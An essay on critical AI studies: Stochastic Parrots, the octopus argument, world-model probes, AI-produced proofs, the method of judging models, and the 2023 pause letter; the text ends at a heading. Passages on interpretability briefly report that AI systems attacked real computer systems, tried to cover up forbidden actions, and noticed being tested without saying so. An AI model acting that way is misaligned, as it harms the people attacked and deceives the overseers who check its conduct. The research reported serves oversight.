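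Fluent machine-generated text can do harm when readers trust it. In 2017 Facebook's translation program translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and the police arrested him. A clumsier translation might have made a reader suspicious. Bender and colleagues also pointed out that such text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it, a worry Weizenbaum had raised about computers in 1972.

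### How Gebru left Google

Both sides agree that Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper after she and her co-authors submitted it to a conference, as Fortune (2020) reported. They disagree about why, and about whether she resigned.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints. He wrote that Google wanted two weeks to review a paper, but the team had given it one day and submitted without waiting. Reviewers decided that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru then emailed a list of conditions, including the names of everyone consulted in the review. If Google refused, she would leave and work on setting an end date. Dean wrote that Google accepted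 her resignation.

Gebru gave her side in an email that Platformer also reprints and in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020). She said she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In two months, the policy staff had sent her only requests for updates. In late November a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the 27th. The objections were in a confidential document that a manager could only read aloud to her. She wrote a six-page response, and Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it. Gebru says she asked to discuss a last date after her holiday. Google cut off her account before she returned, and she learned from her own team that she no longer had a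 job.

The two accounts of how Gebru's job ended differ less than they seem to. By Dean's account, Gebru offered to negotiate an end date and Google picked one for her. Whether that was a resignation or a dismissal is partly a legal question. Dean's criticism of the paper itself is weaker. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft with 128 references, which did mention research on smaller models and on measuring bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

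By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". The published paper lists four authors, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". This was Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, whom Google fired in February 2021. Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits three more colleagues, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, whose names are missing from the paper. Whittaker's claim that dependence on companies silences researchers is usually hard to test, but here Google's order to withdraw the paper is on record. The paper came out anyway and became far more famous than it would have been without the order. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021.

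### The octopus

The claim about meaning comes from an earlier paper, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), from 2020. The paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and won a prize at the field's main conference, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate.

Bender and Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to convey. The relation can be written as a set of pairs (e, i), one of which might join "It's cold in here" to the intention of getting someone to shut the window. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A language model's training text contains only expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text can teach it the relation.

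Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

At first A notices nothing, because the messages are mostly chat about daily life and she needs only a plausible reply. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build the device or report on how it works. But B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A alone gave the reply its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and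 asks how to make a weapon. O has no stock answer that would help, so A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and one of its answers was "You're not going to get away with this!" They also prompted it five times with "Three plus five equals". It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once drifted into a story. They wrote that GPT-2 could not do simple arithmetic, and argued that the same was true of "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

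That prediction was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI's researchers had reported that GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in their test after seeing a few worked examples. They found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training data, so GPT-3 was not simply looking up the answers.

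The octopus story contains two separate claims. The first is that O lacks meaning, which follows almost directly from the definition of meaning, since O has no access to what A and B intend. The second is that O's ignorance will eventually show in what it writes. Bender and Koller thought it would, because people keep finding new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that anything that lacks meaning can rely only on memory.

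Bender and Koller were more careful about the limits of their argument than many who now cite it. It covers systems that learn from text alone. They accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training also included photographs, or signals about whether a message succeeded. They argue that a model trained only on Java code, without seeing what the code does when run, could not learn to execute a program, but that it might if it could make use of tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Companies now train models on images, on human ratings and on programs that run and either pass or fail, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The argument as Bender and Koller stated it doesn't cover these models. In a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) still presented the octopus as an answer to claims that language models understand, and described GPT-3 and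 similar models as having text as their only input.

### A board that nobody showed the model

Researchers have also looked inside models to see whether they contain anything besides patterns of words. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues used the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. It learned to make a legal move almost every time. To test whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy did almost as well on the games that had been left out.

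They then trained a second, much smaller program to work out the board position from the first model's internal numbers. It got about 98% of the squares right. This alone would not show that the model used the information, so they altered the internal numbers to represent a board with one disc flipped. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

So a program trained only to predict the next symbol had built something like a picture of what the symbols described, and it relied on that picture. This directly answers the point about memorising infinitely many replies, but it doesn't show that models understand English, because a list of Othello moves fixes the position completely, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the world it describes. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark came closer to the case of ordinary language in 2023, when they recovered the approximate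 latitude and longitude of cities from the internal numbers of Meta's Llama 2. Bender could still object that an octopus with a good chart of the islands has no experience of the things on them.

### Words that nobody meant

Literary critics argued about whether text needs a speaker long before chatbots existed. In 1982 Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels asked readers to imagine a wave that washes up a beach and leaves a verse of Wordsworth in the sand. They held that if no one wrote the marks, the marks only look like words. Many critics trained in French theory disagreed. They thought that words get their meaning from their relations to other words in a system that no individual controls, and that a writer's intentions don't settle what a text means.

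Ted Underwood, a scholar who studies literature with computers, sees language models as evidence for the second view. In 2023 he wrote that they gave empirical support to the thesis that language is "a system that actively determines the contours of the thinkable". *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* quotes this passage with approval. If language only expressed thoughts that people already had, it would be odd that a machine could learn so much from language alone. More recently, in *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood wrote about AI agents that post on social media. When one makes a wry remark, it literally "didn't mean anything by it". He sees this as an advantage, one that marionettes also have over actors, because a puppet never slips out of its role. In another post he suggests that AI is a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, and that learning to imitate a culture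 is no less valuable than general intelligence.

Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, develops a related position in *Language Machines* (2025). He thinks that language models generate language without being minds, and that critics who compare them with minds miss that language is a cultural system with its own workings. He uses the term "remainder humanism" for the usual defence of the human, which defines the human as whatever machines can't yet do, a definition that has to shrink every time the machines improve.

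Lauren Goodlad, the editor of *Critical AI*, took the other side in a 2026 essay for the journal *Representations*, which she summarised in an interview, University of California Press' *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026). Her terms come from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for whom a sign joins a signifier (a sound or written shape, such as "tree") to a signified (the concept of a tree). Goodlad argues that language models train on signifiers and never on whole signs. People speak because they want someone to know something, which she calls, after the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, the "desire to say". She thinks literary critics became squeamish about intention after reading such theorists in graduate school, although they rely on it whenever they help a student find out what she wants to write.

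Saussure's terms don't settle the matter in Goodlad's favor, because Saussure's signified is a concept, not an object in the world. He also held that concepts get their boundaries from their contrasts with one another, and a model that learns how "tree", "bush" and "shrub" differ in use has learned something about those boundaries. Underwood and Weatherby build on this part of the tradition. Goodlad's point about the desire to say is stronger. A condolence letter matters because somebody wanted to write it, and a better-phrased one from a chatbot doesn't replace it. Instructions for assembling a bookcase are different, since the reader only needs them to work. Much of the dispute about meaning arises because one side has texts like the letter in mind and the other has texts like the instructions.

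### Whether the product works

Bender went further in *The AI Con* (2025), a book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They call the AI industry's promises a con and language models "synthetic text extruding machines", and they recommend refusing them. In a critical review for The Philosophical Salon (2026), a writer who wants AI under public control praises the sections on labour and public services, where Bender and Hanna show how promises of robot doctors and teachers give governments an excuse for cuts.

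The reviewer's main charge is that the book contradicts itself. Bender and Hanna write that what companies are developing as AI "does not work" for most people alive today, but they also describe illustrators, translators and editors who have lost work to it. The reviewer asks why anyone would want the output if it were garbage. This objection is good but not decisive, because a film studio may replace a concept artist with something worse that is much cheaper, and a newspaper's owner may save money while readers put up with the errors. But the output still has to be passable for this to happen, and Bender has denied that it is. According to the review, she said in a 2024 lecture that a language model is right only by chance, and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers every question with one of twenty stock phrases.

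As a claim about accuracy, that is false. The PhD-level science test that Epoch AI used in its study of prices offers four answers to each question, so guessing would get about 25% right. One of OpenAI's models was already getting about 75% in January 2025. Bender may only have meant that nothing in a model aims at the truth, but answers that are right three times as often as chance are still informative.

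### What models had done by late 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by two computer scientists, reported that OpenAI had written out its results in full in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

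A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, all lie on one line. For over a century mathematicians could show only that each lay less than 1/2 away from it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recalls that an earlier AI proof had reduced this distance to 3/8. The new proof reduces it to zero. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude, as 17.4 million lines of Lean code. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the next day the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared their "full confidence" that it was correct.

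Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, meant his headline to make fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots," but many people on social media took it literally and scolded him for insulting the models.

In a more modest example from the humanities, the political scientist Yascha Mounk spent a morning getting Claude to write a political theory paper, and judged that a serious journal would publish it after minor revisions. A February 2026 Irish Times column, *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence*, reports that the paper's references needed checking and that it was not strikingly original, which Mounk thinks is also true of most academic work.

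### What this refutes

These results refute the claim that language models will not do difficult intellectual work, but the 2021 paper did not quite make that claim. Bender and colleagues wrote that models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". A defender can point out that a Lean proof is such a task, because the checker applies rules to symbols without using their meaning. But if the restriction admits the hardest problems in mathematics, it excludes very little. Many readers wrongly inferred that a model can't do a task because it only manipulates form, and Bender and Koller made the same inference about arithmetic.

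In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has doubted language models for years, replies that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have managed it alone. This is a fair correction to people who thought Alpöge had typed in one request. But Alpöge, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes guiding the work until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so Claude was doing difficult work even though it needed direction.

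The claim that models are unreliable still holds. The proof is not evidence against it, because mathematicians trust Lean to check the proof and don't need to trust Claude. When a model makes a false step, Lean rejects it and the model tries again. Few other subjects have such a checker, so somebody had to go through Mounk's references by hand. Part of the cause of unreliability is how companies test models. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), point out that most tests give no marks for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that gives that answer. That may be fixable, so the unreliability of present systems is a poor basis for predictions about future ones.

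The claim that models do not understand can mean two things. If it means that nothing inside a model corresponds to what the text is about, the Othello experiment and the work on maps refute it. If it means that a model has no intentions and takes no part in a shared life with the people it writes to, neither test scores nor the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can refute it. Critics can still hold this second view, but they can't use it to predict what models will fail at.

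Some critics now make objections that do not depend on whether a model's output is correct. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) came out on the day of the announcement, before the proof was checked, and its doubt about the proof's correctness lasted only a day. Its main objection is that no human understood the proof or could answer for it. The association thinks that AI companies are replacing understanding with technical validity while gathering power over science. This is Weizenbaum's argument about responsibility, applied to a correct result. The complaint about the proof's length is already weaker. Alpöge admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages, which Marcus had repeated as a sign of inelegance, was a joke, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has since confirmed a version of 76,000 lines, less than half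 of one percent of the original.

Others have conceded almost nothing. In her August 2026 interview, less than a month before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Goodlad stood by virtually every sentence of a special issue on chatbots that she had co-edited in 2024. She also said that powerful companies were working to make people believe that AI evolves quickly.

The Irish Times columnist had complained in February that criticism of AI was "curiously uninformed about the technology". The columnist thought the critics' fears about capitalism, jobs and the environment were fully justified, but objected that they projected those fears onto AI. The complaint is unfair to Bender and Gebru, who know the field from the inside and whose arguments about undocumented data and accountability have held up well, but it fits people who kept applying a phrase from a 2021 paper about BERT and GPT-3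 without looking at later models. Offert and Raley make much the same complaint about their own colleagues.

Bender's recent advice makes the problem worse, though. In the February lecture she told humanities scholars not to "hold space" for AI that might work in other fields, because admitting that protein-folding programs help biologists makes it harder to criticise chatbots wholeheartedly. She distinguished those programs, which learn from carefully built datasets, from machines that extrude text. Nine months later, a text-generating model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

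## Whether one wrong answer can discredit a model: the dispute over method

For a few years, image generators that could draw a convincing cathedral drew hands with six or seven fingers, even when the user asked for a perfect human hand with five. Critics cited the fault in articles and lectures as evidence of what such systems could not understand. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) note in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* that it even appeared in an academic project on the authenticity of war photographs, where real hands may well be missing fingers. Newer generators could draw hands correctly, and the criticism that depended on the fault lost most of its force.

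Fabian Offert, one of the advocates of critical machine learning studies, and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal, of the University of Basel, criticise their own field, themselves included. They compare the habit of publishing a model's silly answers with red teaming, in which a company has people attack its system so that it can repair the weaknesses. A critic who does this is always behind, because the company repairs each fault and the critic has to find another. They trace the habit to three assumptions: that one output can represent a system that samples its answers, that every model is a black box, and that a fixed chain leads from input through algorithm to harm.

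### One run and a hundred

Chatbots usually pick at random among the likely next words, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. If a model gets a question wrong in 5% of runs, someone who asks once has a 95% chance of getting a right answer and may conclude that the model knows the subject. A single wrong answer shows only that errors are not extremely rare. The usual statistical standard rules out any error rate that would produce the observed result less than one time in twenty, so one wrong answer is consistent with any error rate from 5% to 100%.

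If a model gets a question wrong 5% of the time and a critic asks it 100 times, it will make about five errors, and between two and nine in roughly 93% of such tests. A critic who counts exactly five can estimate that the error rate is between 2% and 11%. That is enough to reject both "it never gets this wrong" and "it is right only by chance", but too imprecise to distinguish models with similar error rates. If a rival model errs in 10% of runs, it will look no worse than the first model in about one comparison out of nine. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 runs.

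The calculation assumes that the critic reports every attempt. With an error rate of 5%, someone who asks 14 times is more likely than not to get at least one wrong answer, and that answer goes into the article. A company that advertises its model's best answer is selecting in the same way. Asking one question 100 times measures only how the model answers that question. To judge what a model knows about Nigerian novels, a critic needs many questions, chosen by somebody who has read the novels.

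Offert and Dhaliwal find the statistical idea in Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game, which people tend to remember as one dramatic conversation. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling computer from human after five minutes. Checking that means averaging over many conversations. (Offert and Dhaliwal restate it as the computer winning with a likelihood of 70:30, which seems to turn the figure round, since the machine would have to fool people in only three games out of ten. Their reference for BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, also leads to an unrelated benchmark for databases. One wrong reference doesn't discredit a paper either.)

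They conclude that probabilistic systems "necessarily require a probabilistic form of critique". They don't want the humanities to copy technical benchmarks, and they mock studies that try to prove machines can make art by asking people which of two small pictures they prefer.

The charge of judging a model by one wrong answer is unfair to some critics of AI. *Gender Shades* reported error rates over many portraits, so companies could not dismiss the result as a single error. The charge fits Bender and Koller's arithmetic test much better, because five continuations of one prompt were reasonable evidence about GPT-2 on that prompt but almost no evidence about models trained only on text in general.

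### What one example can show

Humanities scholars have good reason to value single cases. In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) explain that their disciplines build general theories from close attention to one object. They give the example of *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay. To interpret it, a scholar has to learn McKay's spelling of Jamaican dialect, the history of the Caribbean, how the book was printed, and the choices someone made when putting it online.

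This works partly because the text of McKay's poems doesn't change. A chatbot's answer is one of many it could have given, so interpreting that answer is not enough to interpret the chatbot. But many things in AI are as fixed as a poem. ImageNet's insulting labels were in the dataset, and sampling would not have changed their value as evidence about ImageNet. The text of a licence is also fixed, as is an AI-written article that thousands of people have already read.

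A single case is also enough to refute a claim that something never happens. If a company promises that its filter blocks every recipe for nerve gas, one recipe that gets through proves the promise false. A success can show more about a model's abilities than a failure. A model may give a wrong answer through bad luck, but it could not prove the Riemann hypothesis by luck, so one checked proof would show that it can do that kind of work with expert guidance, though not how often. This is a problem for critics, because most of their examples are failures and most of their conclusions are about what models cannot do.

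The harm an error causes sometimes matters more than how often errors occur. Police arrested a Palestinian man over Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning", and his case would deserve an investigation even if the program were right 99.99% of the time. AI companies now study individual cases for this reason. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team at Anthropic increasingly needs to do "forensic investigation", because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's research page, *Alignment*, lists an October 2026 report that describes examples of unintended actions by its models.

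Accident investigators can find out why an aircraft crashed without knowing how often aircraft crash. Their report is useful because it identifies a cause, such as a cracked bolt, that airlines can look for in other aircraft. Offert and Raley's example of a cow on the beach was useful for the same reason. The extra fingers in AI-generated images could have been equally useful if more critics had asked what caused them.

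### Looking inside the box

Critics often call AI models black boxes, meaning that outsiders can see only the inputs and outputs. Offert and Dhaliwal think this encourages folk theories, which seem to work but have little to do with the mechanism. They cite Willett Kempton's 1986 study of home heating. Many people believe that turning the thermostat higher makes the house warm up faster, as if the thermostat were a tap. The house does get warm, so they don't notice the mistake.

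Offert and Dhaliwal concede that nobody can easily tell from a network's weights what it will do. But engineers base new models on the designs of old ones and often put entire older models inside them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, read users' prompts with a component from CLIP, the OpenAI model that had put children's faces under labels for criminals and animals. A public index listed Stable Diffusion's training images with their captions. A critic puzzled by the fingers it drew could have looked up the captions on photographs of hands, and would probably have found that hardly any mention the number of fingers.

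They suspect that the idea of the black box persists because it is useful, both to critics who take the industry's inflated claims at face value (a habit known as criti-hype) and to researchers who offer methods for explaining it. But the people best placed to see inside models also call them mysterious. According to the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, "nobody really knows how they work internally". Both sides are right, because they mean different things. Anyone with the weights can look at every number in a model, but nobody can yet explain what all the numbers do.

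Some researchers who try to explain neural networks have recently lowered their ambitions. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of a network, breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Others are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits an old image model in which a famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that ordinary design problems in that model were to blame, and he reports that better designs made at least 99% of the neurons in its last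 layer easy to interpret.

Researchers have had success translating a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal numbers and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to recreate the numbers. Training rewards them for a close match, so the description has to contain the information needed to recreate the numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning it.

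This training does not reward a description for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

These results support Offert and Dhaliwal on the main point, because they show how misleading a model's answers can be. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying individual neurons helped to show how. A critic who relied only on such a model's answers could easily have concluded that it had forgotten. Lindsey expects the problem to grow, since newer models solve more problems without writing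 out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

Humanities scholars can use some of these tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their tools for popular open-weight models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, link to a web page where anyone can see which concepts an open model represents at its intermediate layers. For closed models, which most people use, outsiders still have little to study besides the answers.

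### Where a fault comes from

The assumption about a fixed chain goes back to the criticism of algorithms in the 2010s. A critic would use a system, notice something wrong and infer a flaw in the algorithm, or in algorithms generally. Offert and Dhaliwal's example is Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. They agree with Noble that the problems are structural and found throughout technology. But they question whether a critic can draw that conclusion from one encounter with a system, because websites constantly test different versions on different users, so the next person may be using a different system.

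They say that this kind of criticism works only for systems that return the same output for the same input, but that is too strong. Google was already varying its results when Noble wrote, and a search that keeps putting pornography near the top for many people is evidence of a problem even if they don't all see the same list.

They suggest thinking of a pipeline instead of a stack of parts. An assistant that gives a voter the wrong election date may have searched the web, selected three pages, passed them to a language model and sent the draft to another program for checking. The error could have come from an outdated page, a poor selection or a bad summary, and each needs a different fix. The advice to find out which component failed is useful, though the metaphor doesn't help much, since a pipe is as linear as a stack.

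Some scholars already study systems this way. In *session on critical AI practices at the digital conference*, Gray describes a tool by Sal Hagen and Stijn Peeters that collects the AI answers Google shows above or instead of its search results. They gathered answers to queries about Dutch elections to see how Google cited and paraphrased its sources. A collection like that lets them distinguish recurring patterns from one-off results. In another project in Gray's notes, workers document their own everyday use of language models, including errors and hesitations that no benchmark would record.

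### Reading the surface

Hannes Bajohr, who teaches at Berkeley, agrees in *Surface Reading LLMs* (2025) that a critic should not judge a model by a single output, but he doesn't think statistics is the only remedy. He sorts research on machine learning into three groups by the kind of question it asks. The first, epistemology, covers what machines can know or understand, as in Dreyfus's work. The second, epistēmē, covers the historical ideas built into the technology, as in Pasquinelli's. The third and largest, epistemics, covers actual systems, including their owners, data and workers, and Bajohr places Crawford and the *Gender Shades* researchers there.

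Bajohr objects that all of them look for something hidden, whether a missing mind, a buried assumption or an exploited worker, and he cites Agre's remark that AI is philosophy "underneath" as typical. He thinks critics who know in advance that they will find money and power underneath stop noticing what is new. Most people encounter only the text, and they might listen to a critic who began there. Bajohr draws on the literary scholar Rita Felski, whose doubts about critique *The question of AI authorship* (2026) also applies to AI writing.

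Bajohr proposes studying the style of generated text, meaning whatever many outputs of the same system have in common. Style suits the study of a system that samples its answers, because nobody can see it in one sentence. Readers learn to recognize it through long exposure, as surfers learn to anticipate waves without solving the equations of fluid flow. Bajohr calls this ability "probabilistic intuition" and wants scholars to combine it with technical knowledge.

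Good evidence exists for such intuition. In a 2025 study, Jenna Russell and colleagues asked people to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or an AI. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong on only one article. Bajohr cites the study but makes little use of it. The study also suggests that a critic's intuition can be checked by having the critic predict something before seeing the answer.

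His own examples are less persuasive. In a 1978 *Nancy* comic strip, a boy with a Bronx accent who works in a fishing shop says, "They pay me in woims." Someone searching for the strip found a long blog post that treated "woims" as a mystery. The post suggested that the word might be a Reddit in-joke or a scrambled version of "warm coins", but never identified it as "worms". Bajohr calls this style "referential drift". One explanation is that the word splits into two fragments, "wo" and "ims", that have no link to worms. Another is that a website that sells advertisements earns more from a long text than from a correct one.

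But this is one text, and Bajohr admits that he can't be sure a model wrote it; if one did, it is not known which. The site has since changed the post. Bajohr also thinks that any leading model of 2025 would have recognised the worms, so the example is as outdated as the one about fingers.

Bajohr's other example was a text whose source he knew exactly, his 2023 novel *(Berlin, Miami)*, written with GPT-J, an open model that he had trained further on four German novels. The sentences connect smoothly and characters return, but events don't follow from one another. The literary scholar Angus Fletcher had argued that no statistical system can narrate, because stories need causes and statistics provides only correlations. Bajohr answers that Fletcher never looked at any text. Readers of *(Berlin, Miami)* supply many of the missing connections themselves, so for them it is somewhere between a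 story and no story. This is a fair objection to Fletcher's method, but a small 2021 model further trained on four books tells us little about what models can do.

Long exposure can mislead too. In *AI Sprints*, Berry (2025) recalls trying to build software with Google's Gemini. It had handled simple tasks well, so he assumed it could also extract information from complicated documents. It couldn't, but it kept producing longer and buggier programs with cheerful recommendations. Critics who infer incompetence from one failure make the same mistake as users who infer competence from a few successes. Berry's version may be more common now that models succeed so often.

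Bajohr opened his essay with talk of a plateau and the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which he thought better than its predecessor "but not by much". He added that it mattered little whether this was a pause or the start of a decline. Progress continued, and within fifteen months language models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. His argument for studying style still holds, because people now read far more machine-made text. But he also relied on the plateau to claim that the real importance of language models lay in producing text that passes for human, not in any approach to superintelligence. That claim fails because a proof matters for being correct, whatever its style.

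### Who the criticism is for

Offert and Dhaliwal ask who needs to hear that technology is bad, since almost everyone who reads critical AI scholarship already thinks technology is political and often exploitative. Klein and seven colleagues, all with backgrounds in the digital humanities, wrote instead for FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Their paper, revised in January 2026, makes eight claims about generative AI, each with a piece of advice.

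Klein and colleagues' most useful recommendation is that researchers state what they mean by "culture". This would be easy and would improve many papers. Engineers who want a model to suit different cultures usually mean nationalities, languages or religions, while humanities scholars also use the word for the works that people make. A model that gives the answers most Egyptians give in an opinion survey may have learned nothing about Egyptian film, and the survey would not detect this. Klein and colleagues also tell researchers to stop seeking a perfectly representative dataset and to describe whose perspectives a collection contains.

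Klein and colleagues' claim that bigger models are not always better is true for particular jobs. Ted Underwood and colleagues are training a model only on nineteenth-century English writing to run experiments about the past, and a larger model trained on text about both world wars would be useless for that. But Klein and colleagues also claim that the cost of minimal gains is growing exponentially and that progress has come almost purely from more data, chips and weights. Epoch AI's figures on falling prices count against the claim about progress, because cheaper chips explain only part of the fall.

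Klein and colleagues also worry that computer scientists will take ideas from the humanities and let humanities departments close. They call this extraction, again applying the word to something that can be shared without loss, although the departments can lose money and posts. They propose that humanities scholars join projects at the start, get paid for their time and appear as co-authors. They also want researchers who make claims about culture or history to cite at least one or two experts on the subject.

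Offert and Owen Leonard organised a conference on the same problems, *Critical AI Studies?*, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, on 9 and 10 October 2026. The Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning's *Call for Contributions* lists "unsolved problems", including how to discuss the politics of AI without turning every discussion into a general critique of racial capitalism, and how to interpret outputs when one sample may not represent the model. It also warns humanities scholars against assuming they have a monopoly on interpretation, given how much technical research on interpretability now exists.

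The programme for the Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning's *Critical AI Studies?* lists talks on several of these questions. James Dobson spoke on "Technical Hermeneutics", Dez Miller on "Paranoid Reading and AI Output" and Bajohr on AI and the novel. Xuenan Cao discussed the stories language models generate when a prompt assigns them a Chinese, Russian, Iranian or American point of view. Such a comparison needs many stories from each prompt, because stories from the same prompt also differ.

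## The 2023 pause letter and the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Since 2023, critics of AI have often argued with other people who think AI is dangerous. AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, while AI safety researchers try to prevent accidents, dangerous misuse and loss of human control over AI systems. Many safety researchers worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Scholars in critical AI studies mostly side with AI ethics, and some think talk of extinction is itself harmful.

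### The letter and the answer

The quarrel became widely known through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, subject to independent audits, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It has more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

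The letter's first footnote, an alphabetical list of sources for the statement that AI can pose profound risks, begins with "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds drowned these out and hid the people responsible. They wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

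Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, and they listed worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. The criticism is fair about workers and data, which the letter never mentions, but not about synthetic media, since they had just praised the letter's proposal for watermarks. The letter also said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the big decisions, a line they quoted with approval. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate, and they wanted gig workers, artists, migrants and others to have a say.

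Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. This was a serious gap, because a model can beat GPT-4 on one test and lose on another, and nobody knows a model's abilities for certain until it has been trained. Mitchell also said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk had signed it, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post, argued that a pause would mainly hold back OpenAI while its competitors caught up. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month. A commercial motive is plausible in his case, but it can't explain why thousands of academics signed.

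### Does talk of extinction distract people?

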